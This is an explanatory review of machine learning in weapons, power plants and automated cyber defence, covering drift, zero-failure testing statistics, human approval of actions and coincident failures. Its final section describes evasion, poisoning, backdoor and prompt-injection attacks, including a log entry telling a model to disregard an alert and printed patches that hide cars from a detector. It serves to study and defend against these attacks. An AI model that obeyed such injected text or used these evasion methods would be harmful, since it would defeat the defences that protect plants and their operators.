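# Machine learning in critical military and infrastructure systems: security, reliability and human approval of automated cyber decisions

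## Learned components in weapons, power plants and network defence

A learned component is a part of a larger system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Armed forces use learned components to recognise targets and combine readings from many sensors. Operators of power stations, water works and factories use them to find equipment that is about to fail, and security teams use them to detect attackers on a network. A mistake in any of these uses can injure people or cut off a public service, so a person often has to approve what the component proposes before the system acts on it. Much of the debate in the field is about when the system could safely act without that approval.

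To train a detector of malicious software (malware), engineers collect many programs that experts or antivirus products have labelled harmful or harmless. A learning algorithm gradually adjusts the many numbers, called weights, in a mathematical function until the function's answers agree with most of the labels. The resulting model takes in a new program and returns a score. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Its first approvals will concentrate on fixed models, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper that two helicopter makers and an avionics firm presented at the European Rotorcraft Forum in September 2025.

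### How its errors differ from those of hand-written software

In aviation, where the older method is strictest, engineers write down what the software must do, trace the code back to these requirements, and test until every part of the code has been exercised. Bezzecchi and colleagues examine what happens to each step when a neural network replaces the code. Training examples define the intended behaviour instead of written requirements. People cannot interpret the weights, so they cannot trace a given weight to a given requirement. The usual measure of test coverage becomes useless because every neuron takes part in every calculation, so a single test case yields 100% coverage. The network's answers depend on correlations in the data that no engineer chose. The outputs are not random, and similar inputs generally produce similar outputs, though an attacker can search for exceptions.

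Learned components can't be repaired in the same way as hand-written software. When hand-written software fails, a programmer can usually find the faulty line, correct it and explain why the fault will not return. If a neural network mistakes fishing boats for patrol boats, there is no such line to correct. Retraining it with more pictures of fishing boats may fix the fault, but also alters weights on which its other answers depend. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk framework published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists as one difference between AI and ordinary software that changes during training, intended or not, can fundamentally alter performance.

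Learned components also lack a complete specification to test against. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "specification bottleneck". A mathematical proof requires a stated property, a test requires a criterion for passing, and a safety mechanism requires a condition to watch for, but requirements for learned systems are rarely that exact. The gap is partly inherent. Engineers use machine learning for tasks such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph because nobody can write out the rule. They can still specify individual requirements, such as that a pump must never run against a closed valve. Such requirements can be enforced by a runtime monitor, a simpler and checkable mechanism that watches the learned component and overrides it at a set limit.

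A learned component has training data instead of a specification, and those data may have gaps. They may not represent the setting in which the component is used, as NIST points out, and for some tasks engineers have no reliable record of the right answer. Industrial plants record years of normal operation but, if all goes well, very few accidents, so they have the least data on the situations that matter most.

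A model that fits its training data well can become less accurate as new data comes to differ from it, a problem engineers call drift. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) measured drift in Android malware detection, using just over one million apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. Four standard detectors were trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, then tested on later apps without retraining. The best detector missed 1.7% of the malware among held-back apps from the training years, about half of the malware from 2016 and 2017, and 64% of the malware from 2018 to 2025. Its F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms in one figure with 100 as the best value, fell from about 97 to 47. Its false alarm rate also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%, so a security team that judged the detector by its false alarms would have thought it was improving.

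These figures are averages over widely varying years, and a decade without retraining is a harsh test. On an older collection of apps that covered a shorter span, the share of malware that the same type of detector missed rose from 22% to 45%. The usual remedy is to have experts label new samples at intervals and retrain the model, which works but takes time and skilled labour, according to *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection. Some designers instead try to slow the detector's decline. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes FeSAD, a learned detector of ransomware, which is malware that encrypts an organisation's files and demands payment for the key. FeSAD measures how severe the drift has become and generates a new set of features to look for once it passes a set threshold.

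Industrial models drift as well, for example when a plant changes its production process. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, argue that traditional safety assessment handles such failures poorly because it examines design documents and code, which stay the same when the incoming data shifts. Their framework compares live data with training data and feeds the resulting level of confidence into a causal model of the whole system. This depends on detecting the shift, and Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) still list drift detection among the open challenges in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers. They add that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the conditions of real use.

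### Where the components sit

*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, describes military uses ranging from the fusion of surveillance data to real-time decision support and autonomous navigation. A target recognition component labels an object in an image, for example as a tank. A decision aid ranks several options or recommends one, and an officer chooses. Sofia and colleagues want human operators of unmanned vehicles to keep authority over lethal force, and they also want a vehicle to be able to abort its mission by itself when the radio link fails.

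The way armed forces buy equipment makes drift hard to manage. They procure a platform over decades, while its software needs updates within days or hours. A system certified in 2025 will have to carry models trained on data from 2040, and existing safety certification assumes deterministic software. The institute offers itself as a partner for the work its white paper recommends, so it has an interest in making the problem sound urgent, but the mismatch in timescales is hard to deny.

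Outside the military, the corresponding equipment is called operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes such as power, water and transport. Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which arranges devices and networks in layers, from pumps and sensors at the bottom to office computers at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other American and allied agencies, gives examples of AI for each layer. The table shows these examples beside the equipment of an imaginary water plant.

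| Purdue level | What sits there | In a water plant | Examples of AI use from CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Pumps, valves, level gauges | Source of training data, and of readings that reveal deviations |
| 1: Local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | The controller that switches a pump | Lightweight models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
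| 2: Local supervisory | Control software and operators' screens for one process or line | The server that runs the control software | Early signs of equipment anomalies, with alerts to operators |
| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Systems that oversee the whole site, and databases of past readings | The archive of pressures and flows | Prediction of maintenance needs, and recommendations to operators |
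| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Ordinary business IT | Office computers and security tools | Workflow optimisation, threat detection, and autonomous defence of both OT and IT |

Predictive models are typical of levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text in response to a prompt, belong mostly to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the plant exports from the lower levels.

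The harm from an error depends on how the plant uses the output. CISA describes a fictional model that predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. If the model is wrong, the owner may waste money by replacing equipment too early, but an engineer has time to object. A model that directly influences control leaves less time, because problems can escalate before the operators notice them. Nuclear power seems more conservative. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles in its gap assessment.

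Security software is in the top layer of the table but also defends the lower layers. A command from the business network can therefore take offline a lower-layer machine that a physical process depends on.

### Autonomous cyber defence

Autonomous cyber defence is software that chooses and carries out responses to a cyberattack, such as isolating a machine or revoking a user account. It takes over work from the security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's networks and responds to attacks. This work has four steps: detecting suspicious events in traffic and logs, triaging them by adding context and ranking them against other alarms, choosing a response, and carrying it out. For common situations, the team keeps playbooks, which are prepared sequences of defensive actions that a person or a program can trigger.

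Suppose a program detects what looks like ransomware on the server that runs the water plant's control software, because a process there is rewriting one file after another. Triage shows that the server is connected to other machines in the plant. The program must decide whether to isolate the server by cutting its network connections. Isolation would keep real ransomware from reaching the other machines and save the plant. But if the process is a harmless backup job, isolation would disconnect a healthy control server and stop the plant. If the program waits for more information, real ransomware will spread in the meantime.

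The four steps are automated to different degrees. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) distinguish autonomy for detection from autonomy for action. They found about five times as many research applications in detection as in response, and at the time knew of no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. Expectations for autonomous response have since grown. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST plan for guidance on critical infrastructure, lists agents for autonomous response to cyber incidents first among possible AI systems, but the list doesn't show how many are installed.

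The argument for automating defensive action is speed. On the eve of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia released HermeticWiper, malware that deletes the software a computer needs to start. Analysts took it apart and published ways to identify it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later. Lohn and colleagues conclude that early discovery is of little use unless defenders act before the attackers reach their goal. The case supports faster response, but it is weaker evidence for removing people, since a month is ample time for somebody to approve an action. An attack that finishes before anyone can read the alarm would be stronger evidence. Lohn and colleagues also accept that some situations do not need an autonomous agent because speed is not what limits the defence.

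### Approval, veto and unattended operation

Organisations can connect the decision to the action in three ways:

- Human approval: the system proposes an action and waits for a person to confirm it (often called "human in the loop").
- Human veto: the system acts unless a supervising person stops it (often called "human on the loop").
- Unattended operation: the system acts with no person placed to confirm or stop the individual action.

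Approval and veto differ in what happens when nobody answers. If the engineer on call at a water plant sleeps through an alarm, a program that needs approval leaves the server connected, and real ransomware can spread all night. If the engineer only has a veto, the program isolates the server, which stops the plant even when the alarm is false. Whatever the organisation's documents call it, a veto with a very short deadline is close to unattended operation.

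The popular labels are looser than these definitions. CISA, for example, uses "human in the loop" both for engineers who put a recommendation through an ordinary change process and for points where people can intervene in a system that is already updating control logic. Regulators also grade whole applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union's aviation safety agency has separate levels for assistance to humans, teaming between humans and AI, and advanced automation. Its early guidance leaves advanced automation for later.

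One program may have different authority for different actions, which a single grade for the whole application can hide. The water plant might let its security software block a suspicious email without human involvement, suspend an office account unless someone vetoes it, and isolate the control server only with approval. A system's operating envelope is the stated set of conditions, assets and actions within which it has authority to act.

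### Reliability, security, trustworthiness and trust

Reliability concerns failure in ordinary use. The international standard that NIST adopts defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A reliability figure from one plant or one year therefore may not hold for another. Security concerns failure caused by an adversary. The joint OT guidance reserves a third term, safety, for protection against physical harm to people and property.

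The program at the water plant might wrongly isolate the control server because it mistakes a backup job for ransomware, which is a reliability problem. An intruder could cause the same alarm and outage deliberately by rewriting files in a suspicious pattern, which is a security problem. An intruder could also disguise real ransomware so that the model misclassifies it (evasion), or corrupt the data from which the model learns (poisoning). Ordinary operating records help to estimate how often backup jobs trigger wrong isolations, but they are much less useful for predicting the actions of an opponent who chooses the input after studying the defence.

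Reliability and security are hard to separate in malware detection, because detectors face adversaries even in ordinary use. *Trident* describes how malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and modify the code until no scanner flags it. Opponents therefore cause part of the apparently natural decline in a detector's performance, and a test on last year's malware measures a mixture of reliability and security.

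A system's trustworthiness is how much trust it deserves, given its performance and protections. NIST divides trustworthiness into seven groups of characteristics. Validity and reliability form the base, and the other groups include safety, security and resilience, and transparency. The 2023 version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is being revised, according to its web page. Engineers set out the evidence for trustworthiness in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Some of the evidence can come from shadow mode, in which the system runs on live data and records what it would have done but cannot act.

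People can trust the system too much or too little. Staff who have dealt with several false alarms may dismiss a correct one. After a long run of correct alarms, they may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information should raise doubt. An approver with this bias confirms nearly everything, which makes human approval at the plant a formality.

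Lohn and colleagues expect that an agent will need a high level of trust within an organisation before it receives much autonomy. They also ask for targets of capability and trustworthiness that match the risk of each decision. The organisation's trust has to depend on whether the agent meets those targets. A year without a false alarm might well persuade the water plant's operators to let the program isolate servers unattended, but it would not show that the program still detects attacks. The best Android detector raised fewer false alarms on later apps while it missed far more of the malware.

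## What statistics says about how much testing is enough

Suppose the security program at the water plant has run in shadow mode for a year, and the engineers who reviewed its decisions found no mistakes. The value of that record depends mostly on the number of decisions in it. A short formula gives the failure rate that a record with no mistakes can rule out, and so how long a test must last to support a given claim.

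### The zero-failure bound

If a component fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out every value of p that would have made that result unlikely. By convention, "unlikely" means a chance of 5% or less. To rule out a given p, the tester therefore needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, this takes about 3/p trials without a failure.

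To claim a failure probability of at most p = 1 in 10,000, the plant needs about 30,000 decisions without a mistake. At ten decisions a day, that takes more than eight years. If the program makes one mistake, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p, or 47,000 decisions.

The 95% confidence in this bound means that if the true failure probability were above 1 in 10,000, a test of this length would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the program is good enough, because that chance also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

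The trials must also be independent, have the same failure probability throughout, and resemble real use. If the 30,000 decisions come from 30 nightly jobs that each ran a thousand times, the plant has closer to 30 trials, which can only support a claim that the failure probability is below about 10%. Someone must also be able to tell whether each decision was right, which for a suspected intrusion can take longer than making the decision.

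### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

For equipment that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. The billion-hour figure comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours for airliners, though the rule exempted software faults. They don't consider the requirement excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

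Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long a tester would wait to see a failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

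Slow systems are an exception because testers can feed them inputs faster than they would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day but can process it in a tenth of a second, continuous testing would take 1.32 years. They give this exception little weight because slow systems usually need more time per input and testers must also check the answers. It may matter more for cyber defence, where a program might face a serious decision only a few times a week and engineers could replay recorded incidents at high speed. The engineers would need tens of thousands of incidents that really differ from one another.

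Repairing faults as testers find them improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and those that remain rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the rate of improvement from published data on six programs. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total time on test was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70.

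Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule of thumb for an observer who starts with no opinion about the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without a failure, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million.

Very reliable software may still be possible. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly had only three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know beforehand that a new system will do as well. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high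 reliability.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have checked its design, or built similar systems that worked. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor include this knowledge by stating a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updating it with the test results. But nobody can justify every detail of the prior, and when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those details.

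In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor only has to make a statement that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". The method then gives the least favourable result across all prior distributions that agree with the statement.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They asked how many miles a car would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The assessor's prior belief concerned a harder target, a car 100 times safer than human drivers.

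Call the assessor's prior confidence θ, the hard target ε and the human rate p. In the least favourable case, the car either only just meets the hard target, with probability θ, or is only just worse than a human driver. A clean record does least to separate these two possibilities. After n clean miles, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

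Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives the mileages in the table. The middle row is the ordinary zero-failure bound, which the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used in an earlier study.

| Confidence in the hard target before the test | Miles needed without a fatality | As a multiple of 1/p |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 0.75 |
| Not used (zero-failure bound) | 275 million | 3 |
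| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 |

A strong prior cuts the test to a quarter of its length and a weak one almost doubles it. An assessor who started at 95% would need no test miles, so the basis for the 90% matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. They would also look at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be sound.

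A track record takes a long time to build. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 90% after eight successes. Here a success would be a system that proved 100 times safer than a human driver, and confirming even one would take billions of miles. A prior of 90% based on track record alone is therefore hard to defend for a new type of learned component.

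The advantage also disappears once failures occur. For a slightly stricter claim, with 43 fatalities during the test, Zhao and colleagues found that their method required 79 billion miles even with the 90% prior, compared with 5 billion for the classical calculation. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the hard target, because the assessor gave no reason to believe that the system was any better than that.

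A cautious assessment can require many more tests, even when none of them fails. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered software that acts only when called on, like the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. Each call is a demand. They started with a common textbook choice, the uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. Under that prior, 4,602 successful demands justify a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the total probability that the prior assigns to each of three broad ranges, and assumed the worst case within each range. Reaching the same 99% then took between about 39,000 and 47,000 successful demands, depending on where they drew the boundaries. Most of the apparent strength of the shorter test had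 come from how the uniform prior spreads probability within those ranges, for which an assessor may have no evidence.

These calculations still treat the trials as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that, when prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor can become less confident as failure-free tests accumulate. One possible explanation is that a very long run of successes could also occur because the tests were all much alike, in which case they would provide little information about how the system behaves under other conditions.

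### Updates, new conditions and adversaries

The zero-failure bound applies to one version of a system in one set of conditions, and retraining produces a new version. Suppose the water plant retrains its program every month to keep up with new malware. At ten decisions a day, each version makes about 300 decisions before the next replaces it, so even a month without failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. While the plant retrains monthly to correct for drift, no version will reach the target of 30,000 decisions.

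The plant could argue that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing an updated car would need under this argument if the old version had driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the old miles count in full. At 99% certainty, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. This counterintuitive result arises because the assessor had good reasons to believe that the old version met a very hard target, but has only a moderately strong reason to think that the new one matches it.

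After a failure, a developer may want to fix the fault and restart the count of test demands from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. With the uniform prior, one failure then raises the total required from 4,602 demands to 9,229. A fix may even make the system less reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much less.

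Moving an unchanged system to a new setting has the same effect in the equations. The same 19 million and 170 million miles apply to a car that moves to another city whose roads are probably no more dangerous. Conditions can also change while the system stays where it is. In the *LAMDA* study of Android malware detectors, a larger test on apps from the training years would have given a more precise miss rate for those years, but it would not have shown how much malware the detectors would miss later.

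Adversaries cause a more basic problem. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 is an average over inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker who finds one input that the detector misreads can reuse it, and the detector will fail every time. The zero-failure formula also gives the number of attempts a crude search needs. If an attacker has a copy of the detector and tries independent variants of a malicious program, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping through, 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The defender needs the same number of tests, all without failure, to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. An attacker can make that many attempts overnight on an ordinary computer, and should need fewer if they learn from each one.

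### The base-rate problem

Even a detector whose error rates are known exactly can be unfit to act by itself, because attacks are rare. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then raises about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is about 1%.

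If the program isolated a machine after every alarm, it would cut off about a hundred healthy machines for each infected one. Catching all 10 attacks instead of 9.9 would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but their rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001%, before half of the alarms were correct.

The false alarm rate is also easier to test than the miss rate. By the 3/p rule, 300,000 harmless events without an alarm would support a false alarm rate of at most 0.001%, and this network produces that many in about seven hours. To show that the detector misses at most 1% of attacks, engineers need 300 attacks, all detected, which takes a month at 10 a day. They would also need another way to identify every attack, including any the detector missed.

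Security teams traditionally deal with false alarms by having people check them. If each check takes five minutes, 1,010 alarms a day take 84 hours to check, the work of ten or eleven analysts. Accuracy, the usual measure of success, is misleading here because an analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time and would let every detected attack through.

If a second detector with the same error rates checked every alarm, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would confirm 9.8 of the 9.9 true alarms and only one of the 1,000 false ones. Precision would rise from 1% to about 91%. But the harmless events that set off the first detector are probably unusual ones, such as a backup job that rewrites files as ransomware does, and they may well set off the second detector too.

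### A human approver as a second check

Human approval is also a second check, because a wrong action goes ahead only if the program proposes it and the person fails to notice the mistake. If the program is wrong in 10% of cases and the person misses 30% of mistakes, multiplying the two gives a wrong action in 3% of cases. This figure is correct only if the person is no more likely to miss a mistake in the cases the program gets wrong than in others.

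Eckhardt and Lee worked out what happens otherwise, in a model of separately written programs. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to AI systems that write, defend and test software, and the same algebra covers a program and its approver. Let m(x) be the probability that the machine errs on case x, and h(x) the probability that the human misses an error on that case. Averaged over all cases, the joint failure rate is

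average of m(x)·h(x) = (average of m) × (average of h) + covariance of m and h.

The covariance measures whether the two probabilities rise and fall together. If the same cases are hard for both, the covariance is positive, and the pair's probability of failure is higher than the simple product.

In the following invented example, half the cases are easy and half are hard.

| | Machine errs | Human misses the error | Both fail |
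|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Hard cases | 19% | 55% | 10.45% |
| Average over all cases | 10% | 30% | 5.25% |

The product of the two averages is 3%, and the covariance adds 2.25 percentage points, so wrong actions go ahead in 5.25% of cases, 1.75 times the rate under independence. Nineteen out of twenty machine errors occur in hard cases, where the human is most likely to miss them. The human therefore misses 52.5% of the machine's errors, compared with an average miss rate of 30% across all cases.

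An organisation that tests its approvers can easily overlook this difference. If the testers plant mistakes evenly across easy and hard cases, they will measure a miss rate of 30% and believe that approval stops 70% of errors. Ghanem proposes dividing the observed joint failure rate by the product of the separate rates. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and in this example the ratio is 1.75. An attacker can raise the joint failure rate to 10.45% by creating only hard cases.

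The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the human misses 55% of errors in cases that are easy for the machine but only 5% in hard ones. The human still misses 30% on average, but wrong actions now go ahead in just 0.75% of cases, one-seventh the rate when the human and the machine are weak in the same cases. When choosing approvers, or deciding what information to show them, it may matter more that they catch errors where the machine is weak than that they score well on average.

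Whether people and programs find the same cases hard is an empirical question. Ghanem expects their errors to overlap less than those of two AI models, because people learn differently and from different material. He cites experiments in which altered inputs that defeated classifiers misled people only under severe time limits, and even then much less. This is encouraging, but analysts with many alarms to clear are also short of time.

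The formula assumes that the human judges each case independently of the machine. Approvers usually see the machine's recommendation first, and if it sways them, they will miss more errors than the formula predicts. Later experiments on approvers measure this effect.

### Experiments on coincident failures

The best-known test of independence used computer programs rather than approvers. In the 1980s, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied N-version programming, in which several teams separately write programs for the same task and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program, without communicating with each other, that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 trial cases, each program ran on a million random ones.

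The separately written programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, according to Butler and Finelli. But two or more programs failed on the same input much more often than chance would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. People who work separately still find the same parts of a problem difficult, and later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

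*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students, using the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 trial cases. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 115 of the million test inputs, but this happened on 429. Many programs contained the same error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Programs by different agents, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs.

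Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures and the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting is good at removing a mistake that only one program makes, but it did not remove the shared mistake with the circle, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

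One specification is a narrow basis for conclusions, and each combination of agent, model and language had only one attempt. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. It excluded problems that were too easy or too hard to be informative. On average, 88% of the programs that passed three basic tests were fully correct. A majority vote of five programs raised this to 91%, achieving 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. That share was only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Varying the prompts made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, than on ordinary ones.

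Many of the twelve models were small or old even when the study appeared, and stronger models had more distinctive failures, so the exact percentages will become outdated. The direction of the results agrees with older work with human programmers. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also conclude from earlier research, in *Modelling software design diversity*, that diverse versions bring some gain over a single one. These results give a plant that is considering replacing its human approver with a second AI model reason to choose one from a different family, and to expect less from it than its own error rate suggests.

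There is also reason to test the program and its approver together, because multiplying their separate failure rates assumes that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli show how large the error can be, using three programs that each fail once in a million runs, run once per second, and decide by majority vote. If the programs fail independently, the chance that the vote fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If nothing is known about how their failures overlap, the chance could be anything up to about 1 in 100. A test with no joint failures does not prove independence. If joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show none.

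The same applies to human approval. Suppose the program at the water plant proposes a wrong action once in 1,000 cases and the plant's engineers miss one mistake in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one wrong action approved per 100,000 cases. To show this directly, engineers would have to judge 300,000 proposals under normal working conditions without approving a single wrong action, which would take 82 years at ten proposals a day. Planting known errors among the proposals would give an answer much sooner, provided they resemble the errors the program makes.

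## Experiments that attack learned components

Because an attacker can choose the input to a learned component, researchers test the component's security by attacking it. They take a component that works well, search for a way to make it fail, and report how far its performance drops. The result depends heavily on what they let the attacker know and change.

### What an attacker has to control

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts these attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The table shows the four classes that matter most for judging reliability, with examples from the imaginary water plant.

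| Attack | What the attacker must control | What fails | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input to the finished model | The model misreads that input | An intruder alters ransomware until the detector scores it as harmless |
| Poisoning | Part of the training data, or the model itself | The model gets worse in general, or wrong about chosen cases | False sensor readings enter the data on which a detector retrains |
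| Hidden backdoor | Usually the training data and a later input | The model works normally until an input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger | The detector passes any program that carries a certain marker |
| Prompt injection | Text that a language model will process | The model follows the attacker's text instead of the operator's instructions | A log entry contains an instruction to disregard an alert |

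Ordinary testing can reveal crude poisoning, because it makes the detector worse in general, which lowers its score on test data. But if a backdoor's trigger never occurs by chance, the plant could complete the 30,000 clean trials that the zero-failure bound requires without detecting the backdoor. A supplier who trains the model for the plant could insert a backdoor without altering the plant's data.

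The attacker's knowledge ranges from complete (a "white-box" attack) to only the model's outputs (a "black-box" attack). White-box experiments test the worst case. Black-box attacks are more realistic and often still succeed, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries in recent work on classifiers. An attacker can also avoid querying the target by training a substitute model, developing an attack on it, and using that attack on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives limited protection.

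Most evasion experiments solve the same mathematical problem. Let x be the input, y the right answer, f the model, and L a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with δ in Δ.

The set Δ contains the changes that the attacker can make. In early digital attacks, it held changes to every pixel that were too small for a person to notice. For a physical attack, it holds any printable pattern within a small area. The search is efficient because an attacker can work out how to adjust each pixel using the same calculation that a training algorithm uses to adjust each weight.

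### Objects that image detectors miss

Physical attacks are harder than digital ones because a printed pattern has to work at different distances and angles, in changing light and through an imperfect camera. Attack designers simulate many such variations and look for one pattern that works across them. Vassilev and colleagues describe early successes, including printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs.

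Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, ran an experiment closer to military surveillance, although its stated applications are civilian ones such as traffic monitoring. They fixed printed patches to car roofs below a stationary camera. They trained the detector, YOLOv3, on 780 images of one side street and tested it on another 63. YOLOv3 gives each car a confidence score, and by convention a score under 0.50 counts as no detection.

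The attacker designs one pattern on a computer for use on any car. In the more realistic version, the attacker has the public model the defender started from and the same training images, but knows nothing about the defence. In the harsher version, the attacker also has the defender's finished model. Wang and colleagues compared the original detector, one retrained on images of the street, and one trained with their defence, ARMOR. The table gives each detector's average confidence for the cars.

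| Patch on the car | Original detector | Retrained on local images | Trained with ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital, attacker does not know the defence | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital, attacker has the finished model | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed, attacker does not know the defence | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The printed patch reduced the original detector's confidence almost to zero. Retraining on local images gave the best results on cars without patches but left the detector open to attack, so a buyer who compared only ordinary accuracy would have chosen the weaker model. The retrained detector's scores under the printed patch averaged 0.38 but varied so widely that it must still have found some of the cars.

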